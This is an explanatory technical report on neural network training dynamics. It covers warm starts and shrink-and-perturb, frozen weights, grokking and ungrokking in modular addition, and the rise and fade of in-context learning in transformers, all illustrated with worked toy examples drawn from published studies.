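Setting λ to 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh network with small random weights.

A toy network with one hidden unit tells cats from dogs. An old photograph of a cat gives the input 1, which the first weight multiplies by 2. Two output weights, 3 and 1, turn the result into scores of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The probability of "cat" depends on the difference between the scores, which is 4, so it is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%.

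With λ = 0.5, the weights become 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. The network still predicts "cat", but its confidence falls to 73.1%. The scores are a quarter of what they were because the signal passes through two layers and the weights in each are halved. In a network of L layers, the scores are multiplied by λᴸ. Ash and Adams prove that the predicted class never changes if the network has no constant terms or normalisation and its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

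The lower confidence changes what the network learns next. For each score, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. Before shrinking, the old cat photograph produces a gradient of size 0.018. A new photograph of a dog that activates the unit equally strongly produces one of size 0.982, about 55 times as large. After shrinking, the sizes are 0.269 and 0.731, a ratio of less than 3. Ash and Adams measured the same imbalance in warm-started ResNets, where unseen images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones, and shrink-and-perturb evened it out.

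The noise changes small weights the most, relative to their size. If the method halves each weight and then adds 0.01, a weight of 2 becomes 1.01, which still comes mostly from the old weight, while a weight of 0.004 becomes 0.012, which is mostly noise. The method therefore keeps the pattern of the large weights, and with it most of the old predictions, but makes the network less confident and nearly reinitializes the small weights.

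When a ResNet received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images, shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch after every batch and took much less time. The shorter training time implies that the network reused some of its earlier learning. A warm-started network can therefore reach full accuracy without erasing what it learned in the first round, although the successful networks in the hyperparameter search seem to have erased it.

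Shrink-and-perturb also helped when the network was first trained on a different dataset. An ordinary warm start was often better than random weights when the second dataset was small, and worse when it was large. Shrink-and-perturb did at least as well as the better of the two, so there was no need to predict the dataset size at which random weights would become better.

### Why changing one layer was not enough

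Several simpler changes worked less well. Ash and Adams added noise without shrinking the weights, and the largest amount brought accuracy to 54.4%, just short of the 55.2% for random weights. But training then took 165 minutes instead of 34, because that much noise also damages what the network has learned. Shrinking only the last layer was no better than an ordinary warm start. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, replacing a few layers of a ResNet with random weights did not close the accuracy gap. Only replacing the whole upper part closed it, and keeping the lower layers then did not shorten training.

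Shrinking only the last layer also lowers confidence, but it fails, which suggests that lower confidence is not the whole explanation. Lyle and colleagues' interpretation is that shrink-and-perturb makes it easier to leave the old solution at the current learning rate. With Adam, the effective learning rate is η/‖θ‖, so multiplying all the weights by 0.6 makes each later step about 1.7 times as large relative to the weights, in every layer. Resetting only one layer leaves the old features in the other layers at full size, and the reset layer can learn to use them again.

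The result does not hold for every network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 epochs on half the data, then 100 on all of it. Resetting the last layer worked well in VGG-16, a large image classifier without shortcut connections, where both resetting and shrink-and-perturb sometimes beat training from scratch. Penalties on large weights helped most of the small networks but not VGG-16. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compared two ways to continue training detector-design models as data accumulate. The better one varied by task, and the paper recommends a small trial before the main run.

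Shrinking also leaves the proportions between weights unchanged, so it would be useless on its own in the two-pathway model of early deficits. Both pathways would shrink by the same factor, keep their ratio of 990 to 1, and grow back to where they were. Only the noise could give the weak pathway a better starting point.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, change the proportions directly. They replace each weight matrix W with the closest matrix W̃ that stretches no direction more than another:

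minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

If a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, halving the matrix changes these factors to 5 and 0.05, while FIRE makes both 1. FIRE keeps the old directions but stops the strong ones from dominating. Han and colleagues report that it beat both ordinary warm starts and standard resets in image classifiers, a language model of 0.1 billion parameters and systems that learn by trial and error. They say the usual resets are hard to tune, because mild ones do not restore plasticity and aggressive ones erase useful knowledge.

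### Frozen weights

Earlier training can leave a network worse at a new task than if it had started from random weights, an effect called negative pretraining. *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (Zilly, Achille and colleagues, 2021) proposes that one cause may be that some weights stop learning altogether. The explanation applies to weights that affect the output only through their product.

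If the loss pushes the product of three such weights, u, v and w, upwards with strength g, the push on u is gvw, while weight decay of strength c pulls u towards zero by cu. When all three weights have the same size s, the push is gs² and the pull is cs, so the weights shrink whenever s is below c/g. With g = 1 and c = 0.001, weights smaller than 0.001 decay towards zero, however useful their product would be. Once all three are zero, none of them receives a gradient.

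A product of two weights gets stuck near zero less easily. The push is gs and the pull is cs, so the pair can grow from any size above zero if g exceeds c. Products of three occur in many image classifiers because batch normalisation standardises each unit's values and then multiplies them by a trained scale, which sits between the weights of one layer and those of the next.

Zilly and colleagues tested whether such groups prevent learning by starting networks with about 98% of their weights at zero. The networks still reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the zeros were arranged so that no group was frozen, but only 14.0%, close to guessing, when whole groups of three were set to zero.

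They then tried to free the frozen weights after training on blurred images. They added a small multiple of the identity filter, which passes its input through unchanged, and a tiny amount of noise to every filter, and raised the normalisation scales. After training on sharp images, a ResNet reached 89.0% accuracy with this reset and 87.2% without it. The gain was larger in a network without shortcut connections, from 83.1% to 88.7%.

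The reset did not always help. AlexNet, an older classifier without normalisation scales, had no frozen weights after training on the blurred images, and its accuracy was 87.3% with the reset and 87.5% without. When Zilly and colleagues removed the trainable scales from the network without shortcuts, the reset lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.9%. The reset also did not help when the new task had few training images, perhaps because the restrictions left by earlier training are useful in that case. In a ResNet without trainable scales, however, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.4% although no weights were frozen. The reset may therefore have other effects, but accuracy without it varied by several points between runs.

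Frozen weights cannot be the general cause of the warm-start gap, because they formed only under fairly strong weight decay and the gap also appears without it.

### How long the starting weights matter

Weight decay has the opposite effect on the random initial weights. When Das and colleagues trained without it, using plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the size of the initial weights still changed test accuracy by 26.5 points, and training for 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap.

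A simple example with two weights, u and v, whose product must equal 1 shows why more training time does not help. The loss is zero whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 3 and 1/3. As in the two-pathway model, each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the error e, so their imbalance, D = u² − v², changes at the rate 2uve − 2vue = 0. If training takes very small steps, the weights therefore keep whatever imbalance they started with.

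Real steps have a finite length. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the new imbalance is

D(1 − η²e²)

At η = 0.001 and e = 1, each step removes a millionth of the imbalance, and less as the error falls. Once the network fits its training data, most of the remaining error comes from differences between batches, which are smaller when the batches are larger. Weight decay of strength c removes about 2ηc of the imbalance, as a fraction, at every step, even when there is no error. Adam's steps are about η long, so each one can change the imbalance by an amount proportional to η instead of η².

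Das and colleagues therefore measure the time available for forgetting differently for each training method. For K steps with batches of b images, they use η²K/b for plain gradient descent, cηK for weight decay and ηK for Adam and similar methods. They derived these measures from simple linear networks and offer them only as a guide to real classifiers.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the first quantity is only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. The spread at those settings was 9.7 points instead of 22.8. The original settings would take almost two million epochs to reach 4.7.

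Larger steps were less effective with batches of 128. A learning rate of 0.1 left a spread of 8.1 points, and 0.01 left 23.8. At the rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 reduced the spread to 17.4 points, and weight decay of 0.005 reduced it to less than one point. Adam left 4.3 points without weight decay, while AdamW left 4.7 and Muon 4.0. The well-tuned standard recipe, which removed the spread completely, also gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. All of these results come from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

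### Tiny changes at the start

Kwok and colleagues tested how easily training runs diverge by making two copies of a ResNet, changing one slightly, and training both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a loss barrier between the finished networks. Matching their units did not lower the barrier, so the networks probably differed by more than the order of their units.

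The same disturbance had much less effect when it came just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, left any barrier. Larger batches, a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, but no combination Kwok and colleagues tried removed the early sensitivity.

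Adam and weight decay made training less stable. In experiments by Das and colleagues, the same tools stopped the size of the starting weights from affecting accuracy. They make good accuracy depend less on the starting point, but they do not bring every run to the same network.

### The optimiser's part in forgetting

Optimisers also store running averages of past gradients, but these fade too soon to explain effects that last for hundreds of epochs. The formula in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* gives a past gradient's influence a half-life of about seven steps at a common momentum setting of 0.9, and about 700 steps for the slower of Adam's two averages at its usual setting. The gap still appeared when Ash and Adams cleared Adam's averages each time they added images, so the lasting effect must be in the weights.

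Adam removed most of the effect of the starting weights' size, yet warm-started ResNets trained with Adam still lost 3.6 points. The likely reason for the difference is that the loss does not depend on how size is shared between layers, so noise, weight decay or uneven steps can change it freely. Removing features learned from the first half of the data would raise the loss, because they already classify thousands of the training images correctly. Large enough steps can still remove them, but would remove useful features along with harmful ones, which would explain why the warm-started networks that did best saved no training time.

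## Modular addition: a memorised solution that training removes

Small networks trained on arithmetic replace a solution that already fits all their training data with a quite different one, even though the loss puts almost no pressure on a network to change once it fits the data. Researchers can read the second solution from the weights and follow the replacement step by step, which makes this the clearest case of a network discarding what it learned early.

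The task is to add a and b modulo a prime number P, which means dividing their sum by P and giving the remainder. With P = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a network can be trained on some of them and tested on the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Every step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed jump, named it grokking.

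### Addition as rotation

The early solution acts like a table of answers, while the later one works like a clock face. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b, and full turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. The network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

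cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the key frequencies. For the right answer every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, a wrong answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network that the researchers examined most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. The method works for any pair, whether or not it was in the training data.

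Ablation confirmed that the finished network relies on this circuit. Removing everything from its output except the key frequencies lowered its loss by 70%. Removing the directions in the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing. Networks with other random starts used different key frequencies but the same algorithm.

### Three phases of training

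Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could check which solution the network was using at each point in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to do the task alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. A memorised table is spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely harm it. A low excluded loss therefore means the network still relies on memorised answers, and a high one means it depends on the trigonometric circuit.

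| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's answers hardly change, but it comes to depend on the trigonometric circuit to produce them, even for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs stays low because what remains of the memorised solution still adds wrong scores for those pairs, and it jumps when clean-up removes the remainder. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and then drops sharply during clean-up, which suggests that weight decay is the cause. Four more runs from other random starts went through the same phases. All had finished memorising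 by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

Without weight decay, the network did not grok and the excluded loss did not rise, so the network kept using the memorised answers. With at least 60% of the pairs in the training data, the network learned the rule without delay.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar shift in sparse parity, a task where the network must work out whether a few chosen digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. A small group of units grew quickly and came to determine the predictions, while the rest shrank slowly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also attributes the late improvement to weight decay, which prunes the remnants of memorisation.

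### Two circuits with different costs

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes why weight decay favours one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the right answer's score grows, so training pushes scores up even when every answer is correct. Larger scores need larger weights, which weight decay pushes down. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. When two circuits both give the right answers, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to form more slowly. In a simulation where both circuits formed at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed.

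Suppose that the trigonometric circuit needs weights of length 1 to produce the full scores alone, and the memorising circuit needs weights of length 2. Let g and m be the shares of the scores that each supplies, with g + m = 1. As with shrink-and-perturb, multiplying all the weights of a κ-layer network by c multiplies its output by c^κ, so a circuit that supplies a share m needs only m^(1/κ) times its full length. Weight decay penalises the squared length, which makes the total penalty

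g^(2/κ) + 4m^(2/κ)

With one layer, the penalty is g² + 4m². It is 1 for the trigonometric circuit alone and 4 for the memorising circuit alone, but it is lowest for a mixture of 80% trigonometric and 20% memorising, at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. A small output from the memorising circuit adds little to the penalty because the output is squared. With two layers, the penalty is g + 4m. The same mixture then has a penalty of 1.6, and dropping the memorising circuit altogether gives the lowest penalty, 1.

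Varma and colleagues prove the general result. If κ is 2 or more, the best mixture gives all its weight to the most efficient circuit. If κ is less than 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the parameter norm the circuit needs to produce a given output. Their simulation reproduces the grokking curve with κ = 1.2 and P set to 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising one. By this formula, the memorising circuit keeps one ninth of the output, so a network can grok while keeping a weakened form of the memorised solution.

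The theorem does not show which case real networks fall into, because it assumes that the circuits have separate weights and describes the best mixture, not whether training reaches it. A transformer multiplies its input by several successive weight matrices, which suggests that the memorising circuit should disappear. But when Varma and colleagues trained transformers on different amounts of data, the ratio between the two circuits' outputs changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, which looks more like the memorising circuit shrinking. The measurement is rough because they do not know how that circuit works, so they counted everything outside the trigonometric part of the output as memorisation.

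### Ungrokking

A table of answers needs more weight for every pair added, while the trigonometric circuit needs no more for 10,000 pairs than for 1,000. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, with networks that used the rule. So below some critical number of pairs, memorising needs less weight than the circuit does.

To test this, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on only a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. As predicted, final accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply below a certain subset size, and that size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Catastrophic forgetting usually involves training on new examples, but here removing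 some of the old ones was enough to make the network lose a general rule. The same happened on many other arithmetic tasks.

Ungrokking also suggests that, near the critical size, the outcome depends on what the network learned first as well as on which circuit is more efficient. Networks that started with the rule still reached about 70% accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same level. Of 200 runs from random weights with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six stopped partway, at middling accuracy, presumably because the two circuits were about equally efficient.

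### Smaller weights at zero loss

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the period after memorisation without dividing the network into circuits. Its toy model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1. Minimising the loss quickly moves them to about 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 3 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the example equally well, so minimising the loss cannot improve the model any further. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 until both are 1. This reduces the sum of their squares from 4 to 2, and the model can now add any two numbers.

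Musat proves that larger networks behave in approximately the same way. Near the set of weights with zero loss, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to that set. The loss therefore only keeps the network near the set, while weight decay moves it along the set in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. In a simulation of modular addition that kept the training loss at exactly zero, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The proof assumes squared-error loss and extremely small steps and weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used cross-entropy and strong weight decay, so the proof doesn't cover their experiment, though it supports their account.

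If this is right, a network should fail to grok when something keeps its weights large in directions not needed to fit the training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared nine learning rules, which are ways of turning errors into weight changes, on addition modulo 31. By epoch 300, all 27 networks fitted the training pairs perfectly and got every unseen pair wrong. Five of the rules later led to grokking, but the other four had not done so by epoch 15,000.

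The researchers measured the length of the part of the weights that lay in idle directions, meaning directions in which a small change to the weights leaves all the training outputs unchanged. This length was 29.9 before training. On average, it ended between 5.3 and 8.5 under the learning rules with which the network grokked, and between 26 and 135 under the others. The true gradient has no component in idle directions, so weight decay can shrink the weights there unopposed, but some learning rules add a push in those directions. In a simplified model, a constant push of size b against weight decay of strength λ leaves weights of length b/λ, however long training lasts. When Sager and colleagues added a push in a new random direction at every step, the pushes largely cancelled and the network grokked, but it did not grok when the direction stayed the same.

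The weight in idle directions includes random starting weights that never stored anything, so it doesn't directly measure memorised answers. It also doesn't predict early in training whether a network will grok. All the networks given ordinary training with very weak weight decay grokked, even though their weight in idle directions still had a length of 31.3 at epoch 300, more than in networks trained under two of the rules that never led to grokking.

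Grokking can also happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge as the biggest limitation of their theory. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), a classifier of handwritten digits grokked without any weight decay. Its weights kept growing over as many as ten million steps, and its accuracy on new images eventually fell again. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar late fall in modular addition, so grokking is not always permanent.

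### Whether the memorised solution is erased

The loss measures show that the trigonometric circuit replaces the memorised one, but not that the memorised one is erased, because they depend only on the output. The weights give better evidence. In the finished network, the connections from the last hidden layer to the scores have less than 0.55% of their total length outside the five key frequencies. At Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay also multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, so a weight that nothing restores would shrink to about 1% of its size during the 4,600 epochs of clean-up alone.

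A relearning test would be more decisive, but neither Nanda and colleagues nor Varma and colleagues ran one. Ungrokking can't substitute for it, because it began with networks trained on every pair. Those networks had probably learned the rule without a long period of memorisation, so they had no memorised table to recover. Savings are also hard to measure on the ordinary task, because the memorised answers are correct and a network that has grokked still gives all of them.

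Training on some false answers gets round this problem. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced up to a third or so of the training answers with random ones, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. With suitable weight decay, the network first learned all the answers, including the false ones, and grokked the rule. Later its accuracy on the training data suddenly dropped, because it now gave the true answers to the pairs with false labels. Almost all the units that had stored false answers now had the wave-like weights of the trigonometric solution. Batch normalisation could produce the same behaviour, but the memorising units survived and the network learned to turn down their output. In this report's terms, that is suppression, whereas weight decay seems to have caused replacement and perhaps erasure.

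One could retrain both kinds of network on the same false answers and, separately, on a new set. If the old set takes as long to learn as the new one, the memorised answers have been erased. We would expect this after weight decay, whereas after batch normalisation we would expect the network to learn the old set clearly faster. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies a similar test to speech models, retraining them on a language from early in their training and counting the steps to a chosen accuracy.

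A memorised solution can also stop a network from applying a rule it has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with much weaker weight decay on data in which up to 80% of the answers were false. The networks learned the false answers, which lowered their accuracy on unseen pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, accuracy on unseen pairs became almost perfect.

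### From small networks to large models

These experiments favour removal of the memorised solution because a single simple rule covers all the data, the network trains on a large share of the possible inputs, and weight decay is strong. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured the effect of such choices in 384 settings. At the moment of grokking, the norm of the weights was typically 0.42 times what it was when the network had just memorised the data. According to the paper's fitted formula, making weight decay ten times weaker or halving the data each makes grokking take about four times as long.

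The same paper puts the minimum weight decay for grokking at about 1, but Nanda and colleagues saw grokking at 0.3 and Sager and colleagues at 0.0001. These numbers are not directly comparable, because Sager and colleagues add weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, which changes its effect. In a language model with 30 million parameters, this method left 24% of the units in certain layers nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9%. Weight decay can also be too strong. In some of the 7,560 runs of a small network in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), the network learned the training pairs and then lost them.

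*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks can memorise more of the addition table. Liu and Lu found that larger networks tend to learn the rule better even while memorising false answers, so they have room for both solutions. Stronger weight decay made large networks behave more like small ones.

Varma and colleagues expect circuit efficiency to matter in realistic models, but without such a sharp change. Modular addition has one efficient circuit that forms slowly and one inefficient circuit that forms quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Varma and colleagues also suggest that efficiency might explain why weight decay helps to preserve in-context learning, the use of examples in the prompt,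 which can otherwise fade during training. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that language models trained repeatedly on the same data sometimes get worse and then improve again. It compares this to grokking but does not establish that the cause is the same.

Much of what a language model memorises, such as a particular person's birthplace, also follows no rule, unlike the entries in an addition table. A more efficient circuit therefore cannot replace the memorised fact, and losing the fact would raise the loss if the fact keeps coming up in training. Circuit efficiency gives a reason to expect large models to drop memorised answers that a rule can reproduce, but not to drop isolated facts.

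## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In modular addition, training replaced memorised answers with a general rule, but in some networks a general strategy appears early and then gives way to memorisation, even though it still solves the training task. The early strategy is in-context learning, in which the network takes an answer from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which the network uses associations that training has stored in its weights. For example, a network that must label a symbol can copy the label from an example of the same symbol in the prompt, as the induction circuit would, or recall it from training.

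### Naming handwritten characters

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on a task that they could solve either by in-context learning or by memorising. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query. Another three showed a second character, so the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, which made memorising possible.

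The researchers used two kinds of test input to tell the strategies apart. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four drawings of each of two characters and labelled the characters 0 and 1 at random. Remembered labels don't help on this test, and guessing scores 50%. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training but left the query's character out of the examples, so the network could only get the answer from memory.

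In a 12-layer network trained on 1,600 characters, accuracy on the first test rose early and later fell, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training loss kept decreasing throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed that an ability was disappearing. Chan and colleagues had trained the same kind of network in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. The 2023 runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

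In-context learning faded at every network depth that Singh and colleagues tried. When they replaced the drawings with word representations from the LLaMA language models, it also faded in every case where it had appeared. Training on more characters slowed the decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others, as some words are in natural language, delayed the decline, but a very uneven distribution prevented in-context learning from appearing.

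The most effective remedy was weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which prevented the decline throughout training. This suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising does, so circuit efficiency would favour it, as it favours the general rule in grokking. However, the penalised networks learned almost nothing in their weights. Weight decay also helped when applied to the image encoder or to the layers between the attention layers, where earlier studies had located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. The researchers concluded that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorised associations for space in the network.

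Training favors memory over in-context learning even when both give the right answer. One guess is that this happens because an attention head always spreads a little of its attention over the wrong examples, so its match is never perfect, while cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding more confident answers.

### A hybrid strategy takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two layers of attention heads to see what happens inside the network. Each sequence had two labelled drawings before the query. Rotating and flipping the Omniglot drawings provided 12,800 characters for training. The researchers used four tests. In the examples below, character X always had the label 24 during training, Y always had 25, and the query is a drawing of X.

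| Test | Examples in the prompt | Answer from the examples | Answer from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X = 0, Y = 1 | 0 | 24, which is not in the prompt |
| In-weights | A = 31, B = 7 | none | 24, which is not in the prompt |
| Hybrid | A = 24, B = 7 | none | 24 |
| Flip | X = 25, Y = 24 | 25 | 24 |

The finished network showed hardly any pure in-weights learning. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, it scored 0.08% on the in-weights test, where guessing would score 0.008%. Yet it scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where guessing between the two labels in the prompt would score 50%. It could recall that drawing X goes with the label 24 only when 24 appeared somewhere in the prompt, even if 24 was attached to a different drawing. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network uses what it memorized to choose among the labels in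 the prompt.

The hybrid took over gradually between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, a period when the network could use both strategies. The Flip test shows which strategy prevails when they disagree, because an answer of 25 comes from the examples and an answer of 24 from training. The share of answers that followed the examples peaked early in this period, fell to 50% when the strategies were equally strong, and ended at zero.

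### One layer changes and the other is reused

While in-context learning dominates, the network uses the induction circuit, with drawings and labels as its tokens. In the hybrid, the second-layer heads still attend to a label and copy it to the output, but the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself instead of to the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues think these first-layer heads convert the label 24 into something like a typical X, which the second layer can compare with the query, but they could not verify this directly.

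The researchers combined parts of the network from different points in training to find what had changed. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network did not change their behaviour, even at the stage when in-context learning dominated. When the researchers froze the first layer and the input embeddings at some point in training, the network's behaviour stayed as it was at that point, although the second layer kept changing. The network therefore stopped using the first layer's copying from the previous token and reused the second layer almost unchanged.

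This sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appears. The researchers trained a new network on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so that only in-context learning could work. Learning stalled for a long time, but it was quick when they gave the network the finished second layer from the ordinary run. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when the hybrid was also possible, because both strategies use the same second layer.

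The hybrid does not need in-context learning in return. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed much as usual. In-context learning also failed to appear when a network first learned the hybrid fully, from data that only the hybrid could solve, and was then trained on ordinary data. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

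### A model with four vectors

They reproduced the rise and fall with a loss that depends on four vectors, a, b, c and d, whose target values carry stars:

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ denotes a product of vectors that is correct only if every vector in it is correct. Vector a is the first-layer part of in-context learning, d is the first-layer part of the hybrid, and b and c are the second layer that both use. The first bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a constant μ, which in-context learning can never remove. The second factor is the error of the hybrid. Because the model multiplies the two, improving either strategy lowers the loss. The last term penalises having both a and d. In the simulation, d had 160 components and the other vectors had 20 each, so d took longer to learn.

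A version with single numbers shows why the early strategy disappears. Suppose every target is 1, training has already brought b and c to 1, and both μ and α are 0.1, as in the simulation. Then

L = ((1 − a)² + 0.1)(1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

In-context learning alone (a = 1, d = 0) leaves a loss of 0.1, and the hybrid alone (a = 0, d = 1) leaves none. At the in-context solution, the slope of the loss with respect to d is −0.2, so gradient descent increases d. Once d is above zero, the penalty reduces a, and the loss depends less on a as the hybrid improves. Training ends with a at 0 and d at 1. But if μ is zero, the in-context solution already has zero loss, so d doesn't increase and the early strategy stays. In the two-pathway model of early deficits, too, the pathway that learned first left no error to train the other.

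The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will persist if it forms first and leaves no more error than the hybrid. In the original task, in-context learning is at a disadvantage because it must match the query to a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid matches the query to a fixed label. When the examples and the query contained exactly the same drawing, which removed this disadvantage, in-context learning persisted and accuracy on the Flip test approached 100%. In-context learning also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with matched drawings, though it had not fully faded with unmatched drawings either.

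The network's design also affects how much in-context learning it keeps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that ran the same four layers three times. Both alternatives kept more in-context learning on the Omniglot task and learned less in their weights. The grown network scored about the same as an ordinary four-layer network, so starting shallow may explain its result more than duplicating layers does.

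### Words that the model has never seen

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline in language models trained on real text. The researchers studied a kind of in-context learning that works even on a token the model knows nothing about. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" from its position alone. A language model stores what it knows about each token in isolation as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up when the token appears. The researchers replaced some embeddings with random numbers to create unknown tokens.

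Researchers tested the MultiBERTs, a set of language models with checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved throughout training. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences, then applied it to sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings in place of the noun and adjective. The probe's accuracy on these altered sentences rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. Context also came to matter less for familiar words. When the researchers swapped the words to make "The happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified each word by its usual part of speech rather than by its position.

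Despite the probe result, the model might still work out a word's part of speech from context and represent it somewhere the probe does not detect it. As embeddings come to store parts of speech, a probe trained on familiar words can learn to rely on that stored information, which random embeddings lack.

A test of behaviour avoids this problem. The researchers asked the text-generating model Pythia-1.4B to complete arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are". With letters of the alphabet, its accuracy approached 100% during training. With an unknown token for X, accuracy rose early and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing between Y and Z. The model had come to favour Y, as it would if it were simply copying what followed "All X are" in the first sentence. So it may still have been using the context, but in a cruder way.

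Anand and colleagues preserved the early ability in a small network trained on an artificial grammar task by resetting all its embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unknown words became almost perfect and stayed there, because the network could never rely for long on what the embeddings stored. However, the resets also prevented it from memorising useful facts about words. When the resets stopped partway through training, the network learned to use memory for common words and context for rare or unknown ones.

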